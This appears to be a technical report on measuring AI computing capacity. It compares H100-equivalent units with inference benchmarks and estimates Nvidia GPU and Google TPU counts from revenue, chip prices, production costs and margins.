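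The choice of workload matters too. Stored context makes up 99.6% of the tokens in each modelled request. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* gives some evidence on real traffic. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, more than 85% of agents' tokens came from stored prompts. In one consultancy's logs, stored prompts made up 96% of all input.

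These figures support Epoch AI's decision to model long stored conversations, but they suggest that its assumption of 1,000 new tokens per request is low. If 96% of input tokens were already stored, a request with 262,000 stored tokens would have about 11,000 new ones. The chips would then do more prefill, which depends on arithmetic speed, and the GB300's advantage over the H200 would probably fall from eight times towards 2.5 times.

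### Measured benchmarks and who shapes them

Benchmarks measure real systems, including their software. SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that it updates continuously. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that static benchmarks soon go out of date and that participants often submit software built specially for the test. One part of InferenceX uses fixed-length requests, and another, AgentX, replays long coding sessions.

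The agentic part tests much more than the chip. SemiAnalysis notes that the system has to send each conversation to the machine that holds its stored context (the KV cache) or move that context quickly between machines. Long conversations can also fill the high-bandwidth memory, and the system then has to move part of the cache to ordinary memory or disk.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, released a similar benchmark called AgentPerf in June 2026. It replays real coding sessions to find the largest number of agents a system can serve while meeting targets for output speed and for the wait before the first token. The firm's headline metric is agents per megawatt of measured power, because it considers electricity an increasing limit on AI capacity. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the firm gives participants 500 sample sessions for tuning their systems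 but keeps the full test private so that nobody can optimise for it.

Chipmakers have a stake in both benchmarks. SemiAnalysis describes InferenceX as independent and vendor neutral, but its *InferenceX™ supporters* includes Google, whose vice president Bill Jia welcomes benchmarks that highlight the cost efficiency of TPUs. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, work with inference providers and "engagement with AI accelerator companies", among other influences, helped shape the test. Forkast reports that Artificial Analysis developed it with Nvidia. MLPerf spreads influence more widely, through a consortium of 125 vendors and buyers.

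Industry involvement doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the design of a test affects which chip looks best. A longer context favours chips with more memory, and a higher speed target favours racks with fast links. The next table shows how much the ratio between two chips depends on the measure. The AgentX ratios come from Nvidia and the MLPerf ratios from ServerNews.

| Measure | GB300 ÷ H200 | Rubin ÷ GB300 |
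|---|---|---|
| H100e, per chip | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Inference Performance Index, per chip | 8 | 2.2 |
| MLPerf Training v6.1, per chip | – | up to 2 |
| AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro, per megawatt | up to 15 | up to 30 |
| AgentX with Kimi K3, per megawatt | up to 80 | – |
| MLPerf Endpoints with Kimi K3, per watt | – | over 10 (preliminary) |

Memory probably explains most of the jump from 15 to 80 between two models on the same hardware. At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights fit in a server with eight H200s, but Kimi K3's do not.

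Much of the rest of the gap arises because Nvidia's figure of "up to" 30 applies at one speed, 160 tokens per second for each user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older rack can serve 10 users at that speed and a newer one 300, while at 50 tokens per second they can serve 1,000 and 2,000. The newer rack then serves 30 times as many users at the first speed but only twice as many at the second. The IPI averages over a range of speeds and four model architectures, which may be why its ratios are so much smaller. The different units explain little of the gap, because a GB300 draws more power than an H200, so its advantage per megawatt should be smaller than its advantage per chip.

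### Choosing a measure

The main argument for H100e is that the other measures change over time. If Epoch AI had counted MI355Xs by their measured speed on Qwen3.5, the capacity of a fixed stock of them would have grown 19-fold between February and May 2026. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* adds that a model designed for one platform might not fully use another, so the choice of test model can favour one maker's chips.

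Calculating H100e requires only a chip's specification and the number of chips. The same formula works for an A100 from 2022, a Rubin from 2026 and a Huawei chip with few public benchmark results, and anyone can check the calculation. Measures based on memory also have gaps. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Groq's LPU, which has no high-bandwidth memory but moves data from on-chip memory at 150 TB per second. A measure based on high-bandwidth memory would count it as zero.

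H100e is the better unit for comparing the size of chip stocks across years, companies or countries, and for judging what someone could train. For training on Rubin chips, the 16-bit ratio is a useful second figure. H100e is not a good measure of how many users a stock of chips can serve.

The IPI suits questions about agents, such as whether the supply of computing power is keeping up with demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which predates the index, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Measuring supply in H100e would have missed much of its growth over the following months. The index is more reliable for ratios than for absolute numbers of users. The Kimi K3 test suggests the actual number of users could be about half the modelled figure.

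Hardware buyers need a measured benchmark, preferably run with the model, context length and response speed they plan to use. If electricity is the limit, the result per megawatt matters more than the result per chip.

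## Nvidia: from reported revenue to a count of GPUs

A total in H100e is only as good as the chip counts behind it, and Nvidia's count matters most because Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company. Epoch AI builds the count for each quarter in five steps:

1. Take Nvidia's compute revenue, which is its data centre revenue without networking equipment.
2. Subtract 1 to 5% for software and cloud services.
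3. Split the rest between chip models, mostly on the basis of executives' remarks to investors.
4. Divide each model's revenue by an estimated price.
5. Run the whole calculation as a Monte Carlo simulation to get a middle estimate and a 90% interval.

The count starts in 2022, since older chips make up little of today's stock.

### Compute revenue

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, so its fiscal 2025 roughly matches calendar year 2024. The table gives the revenue behind the model's estimates up to October 2025.

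| Period | Data centre revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (to January 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | 75% |
| Fiscal 2024 (to January 2024) | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 82% |
| Fiscal 2025 (to January 2025) | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 89% |
| February to October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | 84% |

Compute revenue for the whole period was $263.5 billion, 42% of it from the last nine months. The estimated GPU count therefore depends heavily on the prices of the newest chips, which have the shortest price history.

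Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* lists $43.0 billion of compute revenue and $8.2 billion of networking revenue for the quarter to October 2025. Dividing the combined $51.2 billion by chip prices, instead of the compute revenue alone, would overstate the number of GPUs by 19%.

The deduction for software and cloud services is much smaller, since they brought in about $2 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $100 billion of compute revenue. Nvidia's cloud business also runs mostly on machines that it sold to other companies and rents back, so the sales figures already include those chips.

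### Splitting revenue between models

The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came between the A100 and Blackwell. The A800, H800 and H20 are versions that Nvidia made for China. Epoch AI allocates revenue roughly as follows.

| Chips | On sale | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | From 2020, fading during 2023 | Most of it until late 2022 |
| H100, H200 | From late 2022 | About 80% in 2023 and 2024, 15 to 20% in early 2025 |
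| A800, H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | About 20% |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | About 13% |
| B200 | From late 2024 | Most of it by mid-2025 |
| B300 | From mid-2025 | About two thirds of Blackwell revenue by October 2025 |

Nvidia sometimes gives specific figures, such as $11 billion in Blackwell sales for the quarter to January 2025 and $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the following quarter. Other remarks are vaguer. Nvidia described B300 sales in the quarter to July 2025 as "tens of billions", which Epoch AI took to mean perhaps half of Blackwell revenue. Read literally, the phrase means at least $20 billion, which would be more than half, since Nvidia's compute revenue that quarter was only about $34 billion.

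The B300's share matters because the chip had quickly become Nvidia's main product. By January 2026, it accounted for most of the computing power Nvidia was selling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The B300 and B200 have the same H100e value but different prices, so attributing $10 billion of revenue to the B200 instead of the B300 adds about 37,000 chips, or 94,000 H100e, at the prices given below.

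Epoch AI counts the less powerful B100 with the B200, and the H200 with the H100. It sets sales of the L40, a cheaper data centre GPU from 2023, to zero, so its model counts that revenue as H100 sales. One analyst forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales in 2023. At an H100 price of about $31,000, the model would overcount H100s by 65,000 to 98,000.

### What the chips cost

Nvidia may not have published a list price for a flagship AI product since 2020, when it offered a server with eight A100s for $199,000. That is about $25,000 per GPU, but by 2023 press reports put the price of a single A100 at about $10,000. Some of the difference reflects the server's other components, and some may reflect discounts and the chip's age.

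Epoch AI collected reports like these and settled on a range for each chip. The midpoint given here for each range is the geometric mean, found by multiplying the two ends and taking the square root.

| Chip | Period | Price range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H100, H200 | 2022–2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100, H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,300 |
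| H100, H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,700 |
| H800 | 2022–2023 | $25,000–35,000 | $29,600 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 |
| GB200 (B200) | From late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 |
| GB300 (B300) | From mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 |

The GB200 and GB300 each pair two Blackwell GPUs with one Nvidia CPU, and the prices are per GPU. Nvidia calls a 72-GPU rack of them an NVL72.

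The evidence is most consistent for the H20. Reuters reported a price of $12,000 to $15,000 per card in February 2024, and the website TechPowerUp reported $12,000 that July. Reuters later cited analysts who estimated that Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion. Epoch AI's count for that year, about 960,000, is close to the analysts' estimate but not independent of it, because Epoch AI used the analysts' figures to help estimate the H20's price.

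H100 prices are harder to estimate because they fell over time and because reports often don't distinguish the GPU from the server that contains it. In March 2024, CNBC cited analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later, the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis saying that Nvidia had cut its price to between $20,000 and $23,000. By 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that the largest cloud companies were paying about $190,000 for a complete server with eight H100s, which is less than $24,000 per GPU, including the server's other parts.

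The model's ranges for 2024 and 2025 are higher than those reports suggest, partly because they also cover the H200. The H200's extra 61 GB of high-bandwidth memory costs roughly $10 to $20 per GB, so each chip costs Nvidia about $1,000 more to make. If Nvidia applied its usual gross margin of about 75%, the extra memory would add about $4,000 to the price.

At least one analyst expected the H200 to make up most Hopper sales from the second half of 2024. Another reason for the higher ranges is a sales total that Nvidia later disclosed, so the model's agreement with that total is weaker evidence that the model is accurate.

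Epoch AI's evidence for the price of the B200 included a March 2024 statement by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the chip would cost between $30,000 and $40,000. Epoch AI also estimated that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at a margin of 75 to 80%. It gave this estimate less weight because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on that chip.

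The last kind of evidence was the price of a GB200 rack, which SemiAnalysis put at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, and the bank HSBC at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of that money goes to Nvidia's networking business, which made up 18% of its data centre revenue at the time. Subtracting 18% from SemiAnalysis's figures leaves $36,000 to $40,000 per GPU, close to HSBC's figure with networking included.

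Epoch AI thought the most likely range was $35,000 to $40,000 and widened it to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it called "somewhat unprincipled". The wider range is sensible, but its endpoints are judgements with no statistical basis.

The GB300 price range is the GB200 range plus a premium of 10 to 20%. HSBC's prices for the two racks differ by about 15%. The B300 also has about 100 GB more memory than the B200, which would add $6,000 to the price at $15 per GB and a 75% margin, or somewhat under 20%. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per GB300 rack, or $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU, but those figures include networking and Apple isn't one of the giant cloud buyers.

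### The server premium

Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers. The server premium is the extra revenue from the other parts, such as CPUs, ordinary memory, power supplies and cooling. Dividing revenue that includes this premium by the price of a bare chip overestimates the number of GPUs.

SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that an eight-GPU H100 server sold for about $270,000, which was 38% more than the $195,000 its GPUs accounted for. At about $24,400 per GPU, dividing the server's price by the price of one GPU would give a count of 11 instead of eight.

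The average premium across all of Nvidia's sales was much smaller, because other companies assembled most of the servers. A 2023 article estimated that complete servers brought in about 20% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. If other parts accounted for 28% of each server's price, they made up only about 6% of data centre revenue, and some of that counted as networking.

Epoch AI doesn't model the premium separately and instead makes its price ranges wide enough to cover it. This is reasonable for Hopper. Blackwell is harder to price because buyers mostly want full racks, and the revenue Nvidia books per GPU depends on who supplies the rest of the rack. HSBC estimated that a GB200 board with two GPUs and a CPU cost $60,000 to $70,000, or $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU. If most buyers purchased only the boards from Nvidia, the right price would be near the bottom of Epoch AI's range or below it.

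### A quarter worked through

Nvidia's $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to January 2025 makes the simplest example, because the B300 was not yet on sale. Dividing by the two ends of the GB200 price range gives:

- $11 billion ÷ $42,000 ≈ 262,000 GPUs
- $11 billion ÷ $33,000 ≈ 333,000 GPUs

The midpoint price of $37,200 gives about 295,000 GPUs, or 750,000 H100e.

Revenue for the following quarter, to April 2025, must also be split between models. Nvidia's compute revenue was about $34.1 billion, calculated from the growth rate it reported a year later. Blackwell made up "nearly 70%" of this, or about $23.9 billion, and the H20 brought in $4.6 billion. The remaining $5.6 billion came from Hopper GPUs sold outside China.

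| Chips | Revenue | Midpoint price | GPUs | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $23.9 billion | $37,200 | 642,000 | 1,620,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 404,000 | 61,000 |
| H100, H200 | $5.6 billion | $25,700 | 218,000 | 218,000 |
| Total | $34.1 billion | | 1,264,000 | 1,900,000 |

Almost a third of the chips were H20s, but they supplied only 3% of the computing power. Taking "nearly 70%" to mean a Blackwell share of 66% lowers the total by only 2%, to about 1.86 million H100e. Using the low or high end of the GB200 price range instead of the midpoint changes the Blackwell figure by 11 to 13%.

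To combine these uncertainties, Epoch AI's simulation draws a hardware share of revenue, a product mix and a set of prices on each run, then calculates the number of chips. It draws prices from a log-normal distribution, in which errors are proportional, so a price 10% above the midpoint is about as likely as one 10% below it.

Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* reproduces one row of results, for the A100 in the first quarter of 2022. The 90% interval is 113,423 to 191,482 chips, a ratio of 1.7 between top and bottom. The A100's price range alone would give a ratio of 1.5, so most of the uncertainty comes from price.

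Adding quarters together reduces the percentage uncertainty of the total when their errors are independent. If four equal quarters are each uncertain by ±20%, independent errors partly cancel, and the year's total is uncertain by about ±10%. If the same mistake about Blackwell prices affects all four quarters, the total is still uncertain by ±20%. Price mistakes probably persist, since estimates for several quarters in a row rely on the same few analysts' reports. The quarterly intervals can't reveal such a mistake, so an outside check is valuable.

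### Testing the model on Nvidia's own totals

Late in 2025, Huang put Nvidia's sales through October at 4 million Hopper GPUs, for $100 billion, and 6 million Blackwell dies, or 3 million packages. These totals exclude sales to China but include any chips that smugglers later took there, because Nvidia sold those elsewhere.

The Hopper total needs no conversion because a Hopper package holds one processor die. The Blackwell figure counts dies, as a quick price check shows. The model implies about $100 billion of Blackwell revenue by that date, and dividing that by 6 million gives less than $17,000 per GPU, far below the price of the older H100.

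The table compares Huang's totals with the model's results for the same period. The last two rows add the generations together, counting each Blackwell as 2.53 H100e.

| | Huang's totals | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Hopper revenue | $100 billion | about $126 billion | +26% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
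| All GPUs | 7 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| All, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The number of GPUs agrees better than the computing power because the missing Blackwells and extra Hoppers offset each other in the count, but each Blackwell has two and a half times the computing power of a Hopper.

#### The extra Hopper revenue

The $126 billion is Nvidia's compute revenue multiplied by Hopper's estimated share in each period. Divided by 4.3 million GPUs, it gives an average price of about $29,000, compared with the $25,000 implied by Huang's figures. Rounding could explain much of the difference, since $126 billion rounds to $100 billion at the nearest hundred billion.

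Epoch AI suggests several other causes. Nvidia may have left server parts out of its figure, which would come to about $7 billion at the 6% estimated above. L40 sales that the model attributes to Hopper might account for a few billion more, but Epoch AI doubts that these sales approached $20 billion. The model may also set the A100 and Blackwell shares too low and underestimate revenue from software and other extras.

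Server parts and L40s could plausibly explain about $10 billion. That leaves around $116 billion, so either Huang rounded down substantially or the model assigns some A100 or Blackwell revenue to Hopper.

#### The missing Blackwells

Rounding can't explain the Blackwell gap, because the model's 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, well short of 6 million. The model may assign some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, which would explain why its Hopper count is high and its Blackwell count low. Epoch AI doubts this because Nvidia's remarks on the split in 2025 were fairly specific.

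Nvidia's accounts show that this explanation cannot be enough at the model's prices. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and at most about $23.9 billion in the next. Even if all of Nvidia's compute revenue in the following two quarters, $33.9 billion and $43.0 billion, had also come from Blackwell, the total would be only $112 billion, or about $37,000 for each of 3 million GPUs. The actual total was lower, because Nvidia was still selling Hoppers. The model's average Blackwell price, with 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s, is about $39,000.

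If Huang's count was accurate and Nvidia had booked the revenue for all the chips he counted, Blackwell prices must therefore have been lower than the model assumes. If the model's $100 billion of Blackwell revenue is right, the average price was about $33,000 per GPU, 15% below the model's figure. That fits HSBC's estimate of $30,000 to $35,000 for a GPU bought on a board without the rest of the rack.

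Cheaper variants may also have contributed. Epoch AI uses the price and speed of GB200 and GB300 systems for every Blackwell GPU, but standalone B200s are slightly cheaper and slower, and the B100 is cheaper and slower still. If these variants made up much of the missing 460,000 GPUs, the shortfall in computing power would be smaller than the table suggests. Epoch AI did not try to resolve the whole difference, because the model also has to work for later quarters and generations.

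#### How independent the Hopper check is

The Hopper estimate is within 8% of Nvidia's figure, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug lowered the prices and raised the estimated number of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's disclosed total. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the cumulative count almost back to its earlier level.

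Its notes on the 2024 and 2025 price ranges list Huang's disclosure as one reason for raising them, so the agreement is partly a result of that adjustment. Huang's figures imply an average price of $25,000. At that price, the same $126 billion of revenue would have meant 5 million Hoppers, 25% more than Nvidia disclosed.

Using the disclosure was sensible, since a unit total from the manufacturer is better evidence than press reports of prices, but Epoch AI can't also use the Hopper total to test the method. The Blackwell comparison is the better test, because the model's estimate was still 15% too low after the changes. A similar error would not be surprising for a newer generation whose total Nvidia hasn't yet published.

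### After October 2025

Extending the count to late 2026 is harder because in May 2026 Nvidia began dividing data centre revenue by type of customer instead of by compute and networking. Nvidia (2026) also gave the old split for the quarter reported that month, with $60.4 billion of compute revenue and $14.8 billion of networking revenue. Three months later, Nvidia's quarterly slides listed $89.0 billion of data centre revenue without a compute figure.

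For the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data centre revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) also gives $106 billion for the Compute & Networking segment, but this includes networking, so it can't replace the missing compute figure.

| Quarter ended | Data centre revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
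|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $43.0 billion | 84% |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | about $51 billion, from growth rates | 82% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $60.4 billion | 80% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | not in the slides | – |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | about $82–86 billion, estimated | 76–80%, assumed |

The estimate for October 2026 assumes either that compute kept its 80% share or that the share kept falling by two percentage points each quarter. The missing figure adds about 5% uncertainty, which is less than the uncertainty about prices.

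That quarter was also the first with revenue from the Rubin platform, which Nvidia said brought in nearly $20 billion. Subtracting this leaves $62 billion to $66 billion for Blackwell and everything else. If nearly all the remaining revenue came from GB300s, the GB300 price range gives 1.2 million to 1.7 million Blackwell GPUs after the usual deduction for software, or about 3.0 million to 4.4 million H100e.

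The GB300's price of $43,200 can serve as a lower limit for Rubin's, assuming that Nvidia charges more for its newer flagship. At that price, $20 billion would buy about 463,000 Rubin GPUs, or 4.1 million H100e. At twice that price, it would buy half as many, or about 2 million H100e. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because revenue from a "platform" may include networking equipment and CPUs. Even at the lower figure, Rubin supplied roughly a third of the computing power, measured at 8 bits, that Nvidia sold in Rubin's first quarter of production shipments.

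The 1 to 5% deduction in the model's second step also needs rechecking. Tom's Hardware reports strong demand for Nvidia's standalone Vera CPUs, and Nvidia (2026) announced in August that the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator for running AI models, was in full production. Nvidia has also signed $32 billion of agreements under which it can earn a share of cloud companies' rental income. If revenue from these sources counts as compute, the deduction will become too small and the model will count too many GPUs.

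The price estimates will also need revising. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honour existing orders, and it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending January 2027. It plans to set new prices for the following financial year. Epoch AI's Blackwell price ranges may therefore hold until then, but if prices rise, using them for later quarters would overcount GPUs.

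The quarter to January 2027 will also last 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Nvidia forecasts total revenue of about $130 billion, 12% more than in the previous quarter, but revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. Converting this quarter into calendar quarters without using its actual dates will exaggerate how fast shipments are growing.

### Orders and announced deployments

Nvidia's recent statements about quantity mostly concern future sales. In November 2025, finance chief Colette Kress told analysts that Nvidia had visibility into $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin revenue from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia has visibility into $500B in AI chip revenue through 2026*. If 80% of that was compute revenue and the average GPU cost $40,000, that would be about 10 million packages.

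The $500 billion figure proved a poor guide to the final total. Nvidia's data centre revenue from February 2025 to October 2026 was already about $466 billion. Some of that came from Hopper, but at more than $100 billion a quarter, Blackwell and Rubin revenue should pass $500 billion by the end of 2026. A figure for expected orders is better read as a minimum, since customers can order more.

In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), Nvidia said that Amazon's cloud division will deploy 2 million more GPUs between the second quarter of fiscal 2027 and the second quarter of fiscal 2029, which ends in mid-2028. Spread evenly over eight quarters, that is 250,000 GPUs per quarter.

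Amazon's order represents twice as much computing power if its GPUs are counted as packages rather than dies. The 72 in NVL72 is the number of packages in the rack, whereas Huang's figure of 6 million was a count of dies. Packages seem more likely here because Nvidia describes its racks that way. In that case, the order would equal about 5 million H100e if every GPU were a Blackwell and 18 million if every one were a Rubin. The announcement gives no breakdown by generation, so the amount of computing power Amazon will receive is highly uncertain.

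## Google TPUs: from Broadcom's revenue to a count of chips

The Nvidia count divides revenue by the prices that buyers report, but until 2026 Google was the only buyer of its TPUs, so analysts had no market price to use. Google ran the chips in its own data centres, for its own products and for cloud customers who rented time on them. Rental rates aren't a substitute for a chip price, because they also cover electricity, buildings and Google's profit.

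Google does buy its TPUs from Broadcom, however, and Broadcom is a listed company that has to report its revenue. As early as August 2023, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Broadcom's Google TPU Revenue Explosion, Networking Boom, VMWare Integration*, ranked Broadcom as the second-largest AI chip company by revenue. For a single TPU model, Epoch AI's cost-plus-margin method amounts to:

TPUs = AI revenue × XPU share × TPU share of XPU revenue × (1 − margin) ÷ production cost per chip

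Broadcom reports its AI revenue every quarter and sometimes the share that comes from XPUs, its word for the custom accelerators it supplies to Google and others. Outsiders have to estimate the other inputs to the formula.

### What Google spends

The table shows Broadcom's AI revenue before and after removing networking products, with its own forecast for the last quarter.

| Broadcom's fiscal period | AI revenue | XPU share | XPU revenue |
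|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.2 billion | 65–70% | $7.9–8.5 billion |
| 2025 | about $20 billion | about 65% | about $13 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $8.4 billion | 65–73%, assumed | $5.5–6.1 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $10.8 billion | 65–73%, assumed | $7.0–7.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, to 2 August | $16.7 billion | 73% | $12.2 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2026, forecast | $21.7 billion | 73%, assumed | $15.8 billion |

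The 73% figure comes from Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, whose remarks appear in Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Using the older 65% would have put XPU revenue for that quarter at $10.9 billion and lowered the TPU count by 11%.

Tan also said that XPU "shipments" had grown more than 3.5-fold in a year. AI revenue a year earlier was about $5.2 billion, of which XPUs made up 65%, or $3.4 billion. XPU revenue therefore grew 3.6-fold, from $3.4 billion to $12.2 billion, so Tan was probably describing revenue. Reading the remark as a count of chips would be a mistake, because the chips had become much more expensive over the year.

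Separating TPUs from the other XPUs was easy for 2024, when Broadcom had two main XPU customers, Google and Meta. Tan sits on Meta's board, so the companies had to disclose their dealings, and Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting that from Broadcom's XPU revenue leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Some of Meta's money may have bought other products, in which case Google's share of the XPUs was slightly higher.

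For 2025 Epoch AI had no such disclosure and compared three rougher estimates:

- Google's capital expenditure rose by about 75%, from $52 billion to between $91 billion and $93 billion. If TPU spending rose in step, it reached $12 billion to $13 billion.
- Google's share of XPU revenue was perhaps 90%, which gives about $12 billion.
- Other analysts' models gave $11 billion to $13 billion.

The top of the first range is too high, because it would leave none of Broadcom's $13 billion for Meta or anyone else. About $12 billion fits all three.

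This step has since become harder, because an estimator can no longer find Google's spending by subtracting one published number. HSBC forecast that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom chip revenue in 2026. By August 2026 Broadcom had six XPU customers, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of Broadcom's earnings call. One of them, OpenAI, had just received its first chips, called Jalapeño.

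### What a TPU costs to make

Epoch AI adds up four costs for each generation of TPU:

- **Logic die.** The cost depends on TSMC's price for a silicon wafer, the size of the die and the yield, which is the share of dies that work. A larger die costs more on both counts, since fewer fit on a wafer and more of them contain a defect.
- **High-bandwidth memory.** This is the memory's capacity multiplied by a reported price per gigabyte.
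- **Advanced packaging.** Epoch AI infers this from TSMC's packaging revenue and reports of how TSMC divides its capacity between customers.
- **Auxiliary parts.** These are the circuit board, the power delivery hardware, and assembly and testing.

The sum leaves out networking, because Broadcom reports networking revenue separately.

For the TPU v7, also called Ironwood, the total cost is $4,600 to $5,500. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists 192 GB of memory, which would cost $1,900 to $3,800 at the usual $10 to $20 per gigabyte. Memory could therefore account for more than half of the total.

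This makes it important to know who buys the memory, and the reports do not quite agree. Techzine's *Broadcom* (2026) reported in March that Broadcom had secured its supplies, including high-bandwidth memory, until at least 2028. But CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), covering the September earnings call, reported Tan's remark that Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers. He was explaining why memory shortages can delay customers' deployments, so he may have meant only the ordinary memory in servers.

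If Google bought the high-bandwidth memory itself, the same Broadcom revenue would mean more than twice as many TPUs. At $15 per gigabyte, memory accounts for about $2,900 of a v7's roughly $5,000 cost. Without it, Broadcom's cost would be about $2,200 and its selling price about $5,200 at the same margin. Press reports of a v7 price near $12,000 suggest that the price includes memory.

### Broadcom's margin

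Broadcom does not publish its gross margin on TPUs. The evidence consists mostly of remarks to investors:

- In early 2024 Tan said that custom chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, which were then about 75%.
- During 2025 Broadcom repeatedly said that XPU margins were below the company average, and hinted that they were also below the average for its chips, in the mid to high 60s.
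- The bank UBS estimated 55%.
- On the call for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Tan rejected an analyst's suggestion of 45–50% and said that margins on AI chips would be "fairly consistent" with the rest of the chip business, which earned 68% that quarter.

Epoch AI uses a margin range of 50% to 65%, giving weight to both UBS and Tan, who has an interest in reassuring investors. It uses 55% to 70% for fiscal 2023. CRN's report that the growing share of XPUs affected Broadcom's overall margin in the latest quarter also supports a figure below the company average.

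Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) gives a much lower figure, a markup of 15% to 20% in Broadcom's TPU business. If that markup applied to the whole chip, the gross margin would be only 13% to 17%, which Broadcom's accounts rule out. Counterpoint Research may mean an extra charge on parts that Broadcom buys and passes on.

A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50% margin and for about $14,300 at 65%. If Google spent $12 billion on such chips, it would get 1.2 million at the lower price and 840,000 at the higher one. If they were v7s, those counts would equal 2.8 million and 2.0 million H100e. Around a 60% margin, an error of one percentage point in the margin changes the count by about 2.5%.

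The next table gives Epoch AI's results for each generation.

| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | $700–1,100 | $1,700–3,200 | $2,300 |
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

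Epoch AI's median price for the v7 implies a margin of about 58%. One semiconductor research firm priced the v5e, v5p and v6e at $3,000, $6,000 and $4,000, close to Epoch AI's estimates. Sources disagree about the v7, the chip that now matters most. The same firm gave $8,000, The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst gave $13,000. If $8,000 were right, the same spending would have bought 50% more v7s than Epoch AI's median price implies.

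### The mix of generations

When Google buys several types of TPU at once, the estimator divides Google's spending by an average price to count the chips. The count depends on whether that average is weighted by share of chips or share of spending. Suppose Google spends $1 billion on v6e and v7 chips. It gets 124,000 chips, at an average price of $8,050, if half the chips are v7s, but 164,000 if half the money goes on v7s. Epoch AI's TPU model uses shares of production, whereas its Nvidia model uses shares of revenue.

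According to Epoch AI, Google usually replaces one TPU with the next quickly, without the long overlap between Nvidia's generations. It tends to produce two kinds of chip at a time, a cheaper one for inference (v4i, v4, v5e, then v6e) and a larger one for training (v5p, then v7). Production starts before Google announces a chip, so estimates based on launch dates would switch generations too late. Large volumes of the v5e, for example, came several months before its public preview in August 2023.

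Google publishes little about the mix of TPU generations, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate it. Errors in the mix can affect estimated computing power far more than the chip count, because computing power per dollar differs so much between generations.

| $1 billion spent on | Median price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| v6e | $4,100 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
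| v7 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

The v7 costs about $5,200 per H100e, far less than Nvidia's chips but slightly more than the v6e. Confusing a v6e with a v7 therefore changes the chip count threefold but the computing power by only about 15%. Confusing a v5e with a v6e changes the count modestly and the computing power threefold.

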